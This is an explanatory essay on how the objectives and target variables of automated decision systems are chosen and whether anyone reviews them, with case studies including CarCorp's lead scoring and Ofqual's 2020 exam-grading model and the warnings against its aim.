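# Do the people who set an automated system's objective keep checking it?

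## How an automated system gets its objective and how the objective goes out of date

An automated decision system is software that scores, sorts or selects people or cases, and either makes a decision about them or advises someone who does. Lenders use such systems to decide on loan applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Each system has an objective, which is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, stated in ordinary words. Examples are "lend to people who will repay" and "give the extra nursing to the patients who need it most". Somebody chose the objective for reasons that made sense at the time, and the software will keep running in the same way after those reasons no longer apply.

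People can check a running system in two ways. Performance monitoring means checking whether the system still does its set task as well as expected. Objective review means reconsidering whether that task is the right one, with authority to change it. People often call both "review", and an organisation can do a lot of performance monitoring without ever reviewing the objective.

### From an objective to a decision

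A computer cannot work directly on an objective stated in ordinary words, so someone first has to replace it with a target variable, the measurable quantity that the system will predict or optimise. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives an example from lending. A bank cares about creditworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, so its analysts predict the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. The missed payment is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for creditworthiness. Inputs to a system can be proxies too.

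A model then estimates the target variable from what the organisation knows about each case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes the estimate as R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the target outcome Y for a person whose recorded characteristics X take the value x. Finally, a decision rule turns the estimate into an action. The rule is commonly a threshold t, and the organisation acts on everyone for whom R(x) > t. The organisation may base the threshold on a budget (if there are 200 places, the people with the 200 highest scores get them) or on a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse.

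Different people tend to control these links. Executives, legislators or officials usually set the objective. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, note that much technical work on fair prediction takes the goal, the population and the available actions as given, although people outside the model-building team sometimes fix all three. Data scientists generally choose the target variable with business or operational staff and build the model. When an organisation buys its system from a vendor, outsiders may have done both. Managers or front-line staff apply the decision rule and may not know where it came from. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for US defendants awaiting trial, comes with a widely circulated matrix that converts scores into recommended conditions of release. Liu and colleagues remark that it is unclear how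 the matrix's thresholds were chosen.

Researchers have paid far more attention to models than to the choice of what they should predict. Most applied and theoretical work in machine learning treats the target variable as fixed, according to *Target Variable Engineering* (2023). Much of what is known about how people choose a target variable comes from a few studies in which researchers watched or interviewed them.

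### How a sales goal became a credit-score threshold

The most detailed of these accounts is Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of the two worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company from June to November 2017, took more than 400 pages of notes and conducted over 50 interviews. They describe a subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, that collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold those details, known as leads, to car dealers.

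CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock, but everyone accepted that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business. The team reasoned that this meant a person whom a dealer could finance. Because dealers had different approval processes, the task became predicting which dealer was most likely to approve each person's loan.

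CarCorp did not have the data to predict which leads dealers would approve. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and the dealers had little incentive to start. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had, and they settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. The company had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, because US credit-reporting law barred it from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent. The teams wanted to know whether a model could predict the range for the other 90%.

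Different suppliers had cut the ranges at different points, which made them awkward to combine. Market analysis and word of mouth in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the business analysts proposed simplifying the task again, to sorting people into those above 500 and those below. This also failed, because many people fell in a band from 476 to 525, and the best models did only slightly better than a coin toss at separating them. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team could not tell whether commercial credit data would help without first paying for it, and decided against buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

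The goal of pleasing dealers became lead quality, then dealers' approvals, then a credit score above 500, each time for a sensible practical reason. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas under the threshold a person with a score of 480 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas decline to call either version fairer, since matching would also have reproduced whatever biases the dealers already had. They report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of the choice, which depended mostly on cost, available data and the kind of task a model could handle.

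The change in how people thought about the objective may matter more for later review. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it was to classify people near a particular credit score, not how hard it was to define a good lead. Within months, the target variable had replaced the objective in his account, even though the people who had made the substitution were still involved.

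CarCorp never launched the system, so the case is evidence about how teams choose a target, not about what they do with it years later. It is also a single project, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the same company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. One interviewee had planned to use a measure of heart disease as the target for predicting complications of diabetes, but switched to a measure of kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Another, working on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that cut-off. The interviewees were strict about accuracy; one would not proceed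 with a model that scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing. They were more flexible about validity, meaning whether the target measured the right thing. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy fits into one number and validity does not. That seems right, and it would apply equally after launch.

Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) write in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that teams make many of these choices early, before they know whether the project will work, and that "only rarely are prior problem-formulation decisions revisited with a critical eye". This is the judgement of experienced researchers and not a count, but neither of the two field studies contradicts it.

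### Three gaps

A system can go wrong at any of three places along the chain, and it helps to give each a name.

The prediction gap is the difference between the model's prediction and the actual value of the target variable. For example, a lender's model predicts that a borrower will pay on time, but the borrower misses a payment.

The proxy gap is the difference between the target variable and the objective. Police forces that want to predict crime usually predict arrests, because they have records of arrests and no record of most crimes. A model could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still predict crime poorly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe predicting arrests instead of crime as settling on a target of convenience.

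The purpose gap is the difference between the objective and what the organisation should now want. It can exist even when the target variable tracks the objective very well. The organisation's circumstances may have changed, or the objective may have been harming other people all along.

A well-known medical case shows why the proxy gap and the purpose gap need separate names. US health systems chose patients for a programme of extra care using an algorithm that predicted their future healthcare costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it understated the needs of Black patients, who cost less at the same level of illness because they sought and received less care. Most people who retell the case say the health system wanted to find the sickest patients but used a poor proxy for sickness, which a data scientist could fix by choosing a better target variable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan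 note that the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. In that case, the target variable matched the objective, and the objective itself was at fault, which only someone with authority over the programme could fix. Outsiders who see only the algorithm cannot tell which explanation is correct.

Another possibility is that nobody deliberately chose cost as the thing to predict. Liu and colleagues observe that hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers, so their records contain costs. Predicting cost follows naturally from keeping records this way.

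The definition of the purpose gap refers to what an organisation should want. People disagree about that, and no measurement will settle it, which limits what a review can prove. But the gap can still be real. A hospital that kept rationing beds by epidemic rules after the epidemic had ended would be making a mistake, and most of its staff would say so.

### Drift, and what monitoring can detect

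Before launch, a careful organisation validates its model by gathering evidence that the model is suitable for its stated use. After launch, conditions change and the evidence becomes out of date. This is called drift, and it has two main forms. As before, X stands for the inputs and Y for the target variable. The first form is a change in P(X), which describes how often each kind of case turns up. The second is a change in P(Y|X), which describes how likely the target outcome is for a given kind of case. Suppose a lender trained its model on middle-aged applicants and then starts to attract students. P(X) has changed, although any particular student may be as likely to repay as before. If a recession then makes people with the same income and history more likely to default, P(Y|X) has changed too.

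Changes in policy can cause drift as well. Liu and colleagues cite an argument about "zombie predictions" in US courts, where a model trained on data from before a bail reform keeps overestimating the risk posed by defendants who now get more help to stay out of trouble.

Statisticians have good tools for detecting these changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests for a change in the distribution of inputs (covariate shift) and a change in how outcomes depend on inputs (concept drift). They also propose testing whether the model's performance has fallen from its pre-launch level by more than a tolerance that someone set in advance.

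The two forms of drift need different repairs. A change in P(Y|X) means that the model has learned a relationship that no longer holds, so it needs retraining. A change in P(X) alone may need only an adjustment. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested common drift detectors on artificial data streams. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in P(Y|X). Detectors that monitored the model's errors raised alarms when only P(X) had changed, which suggested retraining that the model did not need. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one stream where the underlying rule had changed, but on a stream where only the inputs had shifted, it used 2,000 labelled cases for a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

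Practice lags behind these methods. To measure errors, an organisation has to learn the true outcomes, which often arrive late or never. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. After three workshops on the subject, the US standards agency NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems in use.

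Yet better monitoring of this kind would not narrow the proxy gap or the purpose gap. The tests measure only X and Y, where Y is the target variable. P(X) and P(Y|X) can both hold steady even if Y has stopped standing for what the organisation cares about. Oda lists the correct response to each diagnosis: retrain, reweight or recalibrate, collect more data or reset the baseline. The list does not include choosing a different Y, and there is no reason it should, since a drift detector has no information about whether Y is the right target.

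A partial exception is a change in medical guidelines, which Dolin and colleagues include among the causes of concept drift. If doctors supply the labels, and a new guideline changes whom they count as ill, then P(Y|X) changes and a monitor can detect the new standard. This works where people judge Y afresh each year, but not for a target such as cost, arrest or a missed payment, which an organisation's records define the same way even if what people want has changed.

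### An invented example

In an invented example, a city uses a tool to select 100 unemployed people each year for a training course. The city's objective is to get people into steady work. Nobody can know at the time of selection who will get steady work, and following people up for years is expensive, so the tool's target variable is whether a person finishes the course.

| | Year one | Year two |
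|---|---|---|
| People selected | 100 | 100 |
| Selected people who meet the target (finish the course) | 80 | 80 |
| Share of those 80 who also serve the real objective | 90% | 50% |
| Useful selections | 72 | 40 |

Monitoring reports 80 in both years. The useful selections fall from 72 to 40, a drop of 44%, and nothing on the monitoring dashboard moves. In symbols, let Z = 1 when a selection serves the real objective, and count only people who also finish the course. The useful share of all selections is then

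P(Y = 1) × P(Z = 1 | Y = 1),

with both probabilities taken among the people selected. In year one this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and in year two 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Performance monitoring estimates the left-hand factor. All the change is in the right-hand one.

Improving the model helps little here. If the 50% share held, all 100 of a perfect model's selections would finish the course, but only 50 would be useful. The imperfect model produced 72 useful selections a year earlier.

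Two different explanations fit the same figures in the table. In the first, local employers have stopped valuing the course certificate, so finishing the course no longer leads to steady work and the proxy gap has widened. In the second, graduates find the same jobs as before, but a large employer has announced that it will close, and the city now has good reason to want people trained for work outside that employer's industry. Only half the graduates meet that need, so the purpose gap has opened.

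The city could discover the widened proxy gap with little effort. If it telephoned 20 of the 80 graduates some months after each year's course, it would expect to find about 18 in steady work from the first year and about 10 from the second. But somebody has to think of asking, and the city chose course completion as its measure so that it wouldn't have to ask. A telephone survey alone would not reveal the purpose gap. Somebody has to notice the announced closure, connect it with the selection tool, and have the standing to say that the city should want something else.

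Writers on management have long made a similar distinction. Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation gets better at meeting a fixed objective, from double-loop learning, in which it changes the objective. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* explains the idea with a household thermostat. Turning up the heat whenever the room falls below 68 degrees is single-loop learning, and changing the setting is double-loop learning. The comparison makes a wrong objective seem a little easier to notice than it is in an automated system, because anyone sitting in a cold room knows that the setting is wrong, while the head of the city's training programme sees only a figure of 80 in a report.

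### Stale and unexamined objectives

An objective or target variable can be wrong because it is stale or because it is unexamined. It is stale if it was defensible when someone chose it but no longer is, because conditions have changed. In the invented example, course completion had become a stale target by the second year if employers had stopped valuing the certificate. An objective or target variable is unexamined if nobody ever defended it against its alternatives. The grade average of 3.0 that the admissions data scientist borrowed from other teams would be unexamined if the university had adopted it only because those teams used it.

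When an objective has gone stale, there should be a record of the original reasons for it, and a reviewer can check which still hold. If the objective was never examined, there is no such record, and the reviewer has to make the case for the first time, possibly years after people have built budgets and habits around it. A rule that calls for a review "when conditions change" will also miss an unexamined objective, since it can be wrong from the first day while conditions stay the same.

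Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Some market analysis supported CarCorp's threshold of 500, and the team had compared it with an alternative they preferred but could not build. They had examined the threshold much more as a prediction task than as a rule about who gets a chance at a loan.

### Four questions

Four questions bring out whether anyone was in a position to notice that a system's objective had gone wrong, and to act on it.

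The objective owner is the person or body with authority to change the system's objective. This is often not the team that runs the system. For instance, a government minister set the aim of the model that graded England's exams in 2020.

An automated system's objective may go out of date because of a change in the system's inputs, in the link between the target variable and the objective, or in the organisation's needs. If nothing changed, the problem is probably that nobody examined the objective, not that it went out of date.

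A review trigger is a date, an event or a measured threshold that obliges someone to carry out a review. US bank guidance from 2011, for example, called for models to be reviewed periodically, which makes the trigger a date. Without a trigger, a review happens only if someone decides to do one.

A reviewer may have the power to retrain a model, adjust a threshold or write a critical report, but not to change the system's objective.

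These questions can be applied to a housing tool that Liu and colleagues describe. In 2013 the firm OrgCode developed a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, to score how vulnerable homeless people were, and many US cities used it to decide who should get scarce housing first. Responsibility for the objective was divided. The federal housing department required cities to use some standard assessment and to put the neediest first, OrgCode wrote the questions, and the cities chose to adopt them. The main change was in the evidence. Outside evaluations indicated that the scores missed some people's vulnerability and that certain groups fared worse, which prompted OrgCode to announce that cities should phase the tool out. OrgCode could withdraw its own measure of need, but it had no authority over whether the neediest should come first.

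## England's 2020 exam grades and the aim the model was built to meet

Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed the model that graded England's GCSEs and A levels in 2020. Pupils take GCSEs at 16 and A levels, which they often need for university, at 18. Unlike the housing questionnaire's, the model's objective came from a single minister, who set it out in a published letter. Ofqual also published the model's formula, so anyone can compare what the minister asked for with what the formula could calculate.

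### From cancelled exams to the minister's direction

Before the pandemic, neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual had a plan for cancelling a whole summer's exams. On 16 March 2020 the department's officials still advised going ahead with them. Two days later the government cancelled them, and Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced the decision that afternoon. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, places the decision between 11.48 am and 2.35 pm that day. The department has found no document that explains exactly how the government reached it.

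Officials had already discussed what might replace exams. According to Ofqual's statement to the inquiry, the regulator had suggested a "school leaving certificate", on which schools would give teachers' estimated grades and a brief commentary. Ofqual thought the public might trust this more than grades adjusted by a statistical model. The certificate was one of six options in an early draft of the department's advice, but it was not among the three main options in the version that went to Williamson. In mid-March, two members of Ofqual's board also warned against relying heavily on adjusted grades for university and college places. They recommended settling those places by some other route and issuing the grades later.

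On 25 March officials told Williamson in a note that he would need to send Ofqual a formal direction. They passed on advice from Sally Collier, Ofqual's Chief Regulator, that the steps needed to calculate grades and hold exams in the autumn would depart from Ofqual's rules and "cut across their statutory objectives". Those objectives, which Parliament set in 2009, include making sure that grades reliably indicate what pupils know and can do, that they mean the same from one year to the next, and that the public has confidence in them. Calculated grades conflicted with these objectives because they would go to pupils who had sat no exam.

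Williamson issued the direction on 31 March. He said the government's key aim was for pupils to be able to move on to the next stage of their lives. He asked Ofqual to have results calculated from schools' judgements of their pupils' ability, together with other evidence, and to standardise those results across schools. As far as possible, Ofqual was to maintain standards and keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. Pupils could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or misapplied the process, but they could not challenge a teacher's judgement. Anyone unhappy with a grade could sit an exam once schools had reopened.

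The law required Ofqual to have regard to the direction but not to obey it. Its board met the next day and decided to give the direction significant weight and follow it. Williamson therefore owned the objective, but Ofqual had some power to depart from it and chose not to.

### Why grades stay steady in an ordinary year

Exam grading already aimed for a familiar distribution of grades before 2020. Ofqual compares a grade to a hurdle that should stay at the same height every year. Exam papers vary in difficulty however carefully examiners write them, so the exam boards, which set and mark the papers, choose new grade boundaries each summer. They start with a statistical prediction. For A levels, they use the results of pupils with particular GCSE grades in an earlier year to estimate what share of this year's pupils should get each grade. Senior examiners then read pupils' work and recommend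 where the boundaries should fall. If this year's pupils are similar to earlier ones, the national results should be similar too.

This practice is useful because universities and employers compare people who took exams in different years and with different boards. If an A became much easier to get in one year, that year's pupils would have an unfair advantage over those just before and after them. The practice also protects pupils when courses change. Results tend to dip at first because teachers are unfamiliar with the new material and pupils have few past papers to practise on. When England reformed its exams in the late 2010s, Ofqual told the boards to give priority to the predictions in a new course's first two years, so that pupils would not lose grades merely for being the first to take it.

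In an ordinary year, though, the statistics only move the grade boundary. A pupil's grade then depends on their own exam script, not on the school's past results. An outstanding pupil at a school that has never had an A* can still get one. Ofqual checks the boards' results against predictions only for courses where more than 500 pupils have earlier results on record, because predictions for small groups are unreliable.

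In 2020 there were no exam scripts to mark. To keep national results similar to those of earlier years, there had to be another way to decide which pupils got the high grades.

### What teachers supplied

For each pupil in each subject, Ofqual asked schools for the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam and the pupil's place in a rank order. It trusted the rank orders more than the grades. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' predicted grades were correct, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. It also found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between predictions and results, so teachers were fairly good at judging which pupils would do better than others.

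The grades that schools proposed in 2020 were higher than the previous year's results. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), 37.7% of A-level grades would have been A or A* if Ofqual had accepted the proposals, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. This was reasonable for any one pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam, and teachers could not know which. Schools also differed in how generous they were. Oldroyd quotes an Ofqual finding that some schools with a normal spread of grades in earlier years had proposed nothing below an A.

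If Ofqual had accepted every grade that schools proposed, it would have favoured pupils whose schools graded optimistically over those whose schools graded strictly. Lowering every grade by the same amount would have hurt pupils from strict schools even more.

### The formula

Ofqual tested eleven statistical approaches and chose the Direct Centre Performance model. A "centre" is a school or college that enters pupils for exams. The model was among the most accurate in the tests, and easier than most for four exam boards to run and for Ofqual to explain. For each subject at each school, it first predicted what share of pupils should get each grade. It then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

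The prediction began with the school's own results in the subject, over the previous three years for A levels. The model then adjusted them for any change in the pupils' prior attainment (GCSE results, for A levels). Ofqual divided pupils nationally into ten bands by GCSE results and recorded how each band had gone on to perform in the subject. In the interim report's example, 78.6% of the top band had got an A or better, against 12.3% of the fourth band. The model applied these national rates to the school's past and current pupils to estimate how much better or worse the current pupils were expected to do than the past ones.

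The published formula for a given grade is

P = (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p), which simplifies to P = c + r(q − p).

Here P is the predicted share of pupils who get that grade or better, and c is the share who did so at the school in past years. The national rates give the equivalent shares for the school's past pupils, p, and its current ones, q, so q − p is the adjustment for prior attainment. The share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find is r. Ofqual used the lower of the figures for past and current pupils, so that the adjustment counts for less when records are incomplete.

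Consider an imaginary school with 50 pupils entered for A-level history. In past years, 10% of its history pupils got an A or better. The current group has stronger GCSE results, which adds 5 percentage points, and Ofqual can match 80% of pupils to their records. The published formula gives

P = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (10 + 5) = 2 + 12 = 14%.

The shorter version gives the same result, 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14%. That is 7 pupils out of 50, so the top seven in the rank order get an A or better. This number would be the same however many such grades the teachers had proposed, because the formula does not use their proposed grades.

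Ofqual's worked example follows the same pattern. A school had 35 pupils in a subject, and 19.7% of its past pupils had got an A or better. The current group was somewhat stronger, which raised the prediction to 22.7%. The top eight pupils in the rank order therefore received an A or better.

One more step could change these numbers slightly. Ofqual gave each pupil a notional mark based on how close the pupil's rank was to a grade boundary, then pooled all the marks nationally. It moved the boundaries until national results in the subject matched a national prediction. A pupil just below a boundary might therefore go up a grade, or a pupil just above it might go down. At the imaginary school, seven could become six or eight, but the teachers' proposed grades would still make no difference.

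The formula has a harsher effect at the top of the scale. Suppose that nobody at the school got an A* in history in the past three years, and that the current pupils' GCSE results are no better overall than their predecessors'. Then c = 0 and q − p = 0, so the predicted number of A* grades is zero. Even if the best history pupil in the country were in that class and the teachers ranked that pupil first, the pupil could get an A* only through a shift in the national boundaries, which would not depend on anything the pupil had written.

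Ofqual also decided not to credit schools whose results had been improving. It had looked at GCSE results and found that only 0.8% of schools beat the national change in both 2015 and 2016, so a model that projected past improvement forward would usually have been wrong. The decision was statistically sound, but it left schools that really had improved with no way to show it.

### Small classes

The method breaks down when a class is small. If three pupils took Latin last year, their grades say very little about what this year's four will get. Ofqual measured class size with a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller of two numbers:

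n = 1 / (0.5/current pupils + 0.5/past pupils).

If n was below 5, pupils received the grades their teachers had proposed. If n was above 15, the statistical prediction alone set the spread of grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − n)/10. For example, a school with 8 current pupils and 24 past ones has n = 12, so its teachers' grades get a weight of 0.3. If the teachers proposed an A or better for half the class and the statistics predicted 20%, the blended figure would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29%, or about two pupils.

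Because teachers' grades were generally high, pupils in small classes did better. Ofqual could have offset this nationally by marking down pupils in large classes further, but it decided that this would be unfair to them and let overall results rise. The effect varied widely by subject. A and A* grades exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, but by 0.4 points in mathematics, where 9% did.

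The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, from 43.9% to 48.6%, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges, to 20.8%. According to the interim report, such changes vary in any year. Small classes probably explain some of the difference, since colleges tend to teach in much larger groups, but the published figures do not separate this effect from ordinary variation.

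### What the consultation asked

Ofqual opened a public consultation on 15 April, received more than 12,500 responses, and published its decisions on 22 May. Overall, 89% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with its proposed aims for standardisation, compared with 45% of groups representing teachers, including unions.

After a small change, Ofqual settled on five aims. It wanted to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, use a common approach for as many of them as possible, and protect them from systematic advantage or disadvantage. It also wanted a method that the exam boards could deliver on time and that was as easy to explain as possible.

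Few people would object to that list, but it doesn't include keeping the grade distribution similar to earlier years. That requirement came from the direction, which Williamson had issued two weeks before the consultation opened. The 89% is therefore good evidence that people wanted fair and consistent grades, but weak evidence that they accepted how the model would achieve them. Support was lower on more specific questions. Only 54% agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades, and 45% agreed with ignoring whether a school had been improving (29% had no view).

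### Accuracy and equality

To test the model's accuracy, Ofqual used it to predict the 2019 results, which were already known. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, the model came within one grade of the correct result for more than 90% of pupils. The A-level figures exclude schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. The model did less well on GCSEs, partly because they have more grades, and reached the same standard in 12 of 22 subjects. Ofqual considered the model's accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

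"Within one grade" is a generous standard when a university place may depend on a single grade. In 2020, 96.4% of final A-level grades were within one grade of what the school had proposed, but 41.3% differed from it.

Ofqual also checked whether the model treated some groups of pupils worse than others. Before using the model, it compared the predictions for schools with different proportions of poorer pupils, ethnic minorities and other groups. That test left out the teachers' rank orders, which might be biased. A later analysis of the actual 2020 grades included them, and tested whether the relationship between pupils' backgrounds and their results had changed since 2018 and 2019. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The A-level analysis covered about 471,000 entries in 30 subjects, but excluded mathematics, the most popular subject.

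These tests compared the model's results with those of earlier years. Ofqual did not intend the model to narrow or widen the existing gaps between groups, so a result that reproduced those gaps passed. The tests also used group averages, which would hardly change if able pupils at historically weak schools lost grades while pupils from similar backgrounds elsewhere gained them. Both kinds of test resemble performance monitoring because they checked how well the model reproduced past patterns, not whether those patterns were a fair basis for an individual pupil's grade.

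### How many grades fell

Ofqual issued 718,276 A-level grades in England. Of these, 39.1%, or about 281,000, were lower than the school had proposed, and only 2.2% were higher. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more.

A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. If teachers overestimate about a third of grades in a normal year, a perfect correction would have lowered a similar share. Teachers in 2020 were probably more generous than usual, so 39.1% is not an absurdly high share to lower. The total alone doesn't show whether the model lowered the right grades. The model based its changes on schools' past results and students' rank, and without exams no one could check whether an individual grade was right.

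The model did well on the measure that the direction had stated most precisely. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019 but about 10 points lower than schools had proposed. Among pupils taking three A levels, 3.5% got exactly three As, compared with 3.6% the year before.

### What the formula could express

Putting the main requirements beside the calculation shows how differently the model handled them.

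| What the direction or Ofqual's aims required | How the model handled it |
|---|---|
| National results similar to earlier years | Calculated from schools' past results and national predictions |
| A common standard across schools | One formula for larger classes, with teachers' grades in the smallest |
| Results based on schools' judgements of ability | Rank order only, except in small classes |
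| The grade each pupil would most likely have got | A place in the school's predicted spread of grades |
| Progress to the next stage of life | Nothing in the formula |

Ofqual could calculate the distribution of grades a school was likely to have got, and this target was easy to express because it was already a set of percentages. The best evidence for the grade an individual pupil would have got was the exam, which nobody had sat. For most pupils at most schools, the two targets may have led to similar grades. They differed most for pupils who were unlike those their school had taught before.

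Ofqual had foreseen this and warned the department in a paper on 17 March, the day before the cancellation, that "some students will be unfairly disadvantaged by this approach". It added that people might think Ofqual had ignored how well pupils were doing and "downgraded" them because of the previous year's results, which would be hard to defend in public. After the direction, a group of outside experts discussed whether to award more generous grades to protect pupils from such errors. They generally wanted each subject's results to stay as close as possible to those of previous years, partly for the sake of pupils due to take exams in 2021, whose schooling the pandemic had also disrupted.

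The aim of holding grades steady had therefore been examined, and it was only partly out of date. Universities still needed to compare applicants from different years, and the grades teachers proposed would have made that much harder. But Ofqual no longer had exam scripts, which had let it keep national results steady while grading pupils on their own work. Without them, it could meet the aim only by basing some pupils' grades on the school they attended. Jon Coles, a former senior official at the education department, objected to the model before results day, and the government withdrew the calculated grades days after A-level pupils received them.

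The direction provided an autumn exam as a remedy for pupils whom the model misjudged. But the department's deputy director for qualifications had pointed out on 17 March that the results would come too late for university entry that year. A pupil who wanted to use a better grade to get into university would therefore have to wait until the following year, although the direction's key aim was to let pupils move on.

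## The warnings before England's results day and the decision to keep the aim

In April 2020, while Ofqual was still consulting on how to keep grades steady, Jon Coles challenged that aim. He ran United Learning, a trust with 87 schools, and as a civil servant he had been responsible for setting up Ofqual. In his response to the consultation, *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (Coles, 2020), he accepted that teachers' grades would be too generous and that Ofqual might have to adjust them. But he thought a grade that was too low would do much more harm that year than one that was too high.

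### Why Coles wanted more generous grades

A pupil who wrongly missed a grade might lose a university place or have to retake GCSE maths, but Coles argued that a pupil who wrongly got a higher grade would do little harm to anyone else. If Ofqual held the national distribution of grades fixed, every grade that was too high would require another that was too low. He therefore wanted to relax the distribution slightly, so that fewer pupils lost out and a few more gained.

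Symbols make the reasoning clearer, though Coles did not use them. Let p be the chance that a pupil would have reached grade 4 in the exam, a the harm of wrongly withholding that grade, and b the harm of wrongly giving it. Giving the grade does less harm on average if

p × a > (1 − p) × b, which means p > b/(a + b).

If wrongly withholding a grade is as bad as wrongly awarding it, a pupil should get the grade when p, the probability that they deserve it, is above one half. If wrongly withholding it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to one quarter, and more pupils pass. A fixed grade distribution prevents this because it sets the number of passes in advance.

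The argument is strongest for a GCSE pass, since nobody limits how many pupils can have one. It is weaker for a popular university course, where an applicant whose grade is too high may take someone else's place.

Coles proposed that the education department and Ofqual amend Ofqual's remit for the year so that it had to balance standards over time against unfairness to individuals. He added that he would not necessarily recommend this in a normal year. He was asking them to review the objective almost four months before results day.

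He also objected that the model predicted each school's grades largely from its past results, even though schools' results vary a lot from year to year. In GCSE English language, only 1,335 of 3,927 schools had a pass rate in 2019 within 2.5 percentage points of the previous year's. In A-level maths, the change in the share of A grades had a standard deviation of 13.1 points. Much of this variation depends on which pupils happen to be in the class. If each pupil in two classes of 25 has a 40% chance of an A, the difference between the classes' shares of A grades has a standard deviation of about 14 points by chance alone. No formula based on past results could have predicted that variation.

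### The letter and the meeting with the minister

Coles spent two months discussing these points with Ofqual. On 10 July he wrote to Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, who had set the aim in his direction of 31 March. In the letter, United Learning's *Grading of GCSE and A level* (2020), he estimated that at least 15,000 young people who should have got a grade 4 in maths would not get it. He said Ofqual had never disputed the estimate.

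He accused Ofqual of ignoring that grading pupils too low does more harm than grading them too high, and of throwing away useful information by disregarding most of the grades that teachers had proposed. Ofqual could make the model more accurate by using more of the teachers' information, but under a fixed distribution of grades the remaining mistakes would still hurt as many pupils as they helped. Only Williamson could readily relax the aim. That would have left fewer pupils with grades that were too low, although the model would still have misjudged an exceptional pupil at a historically weak school.

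Coles therefore asked Williamson for a public direction telling Ofqual to do more to protect individual pupils. He wanted Ofqual to balance the need to maintain standards against that protection "for this year only". He acknowledged that such a direction would be a major and unprecedented step.

Williamson met him on 15 July. Schools Week's *‘It’s too late to do anything’* quotes an email in which Williamson's special adviser wrote that the minister had concluded that no obvious route avoided all the problems and there would probably be winners and losers. He wanted a strong appeals system and autumn exams to back up the grades.

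Coles told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Williamson had said Coles might be right, but "I think it's too late now to do anything about it". Eight days later, Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The email does not include the remark, but that does not settle the matter, since an adviser summarising a meeting might well leave it out.

What Williamson did next is better documented. In *Exam results 2020*, a note on what had gone wrong, the senior Cabinet Office official MacNamara (2020) reports that Williamson met Ofqual and expressed concern about how many grades the model would lower. According to the department, Ofqual replied that it could not make the model more flexible, and the conversation turned to appeals. Williamson had questioned a consequence of his aim but kept the aim.

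In mid-July, Coles also gave Williamson's special adviser three options. The department could let the plan run, which he called the "slow motion car crash" option. It could direct Ofqual to do something different, which he preferred, or try to limit the damage through appeals.

### Ofqual's case against the alternative

On 4 May, Coles had sent Ofqual an example of a different model that gave some weight to the grades teachers proposed. On 20 July, Ofqual's director of research, Michelle Meadows, explained to the department why that model should not be used. Meadows (2020) argued that differences between schools' proposed grades mainly reflected how generously each school had graded, not how much its pupils had improved.

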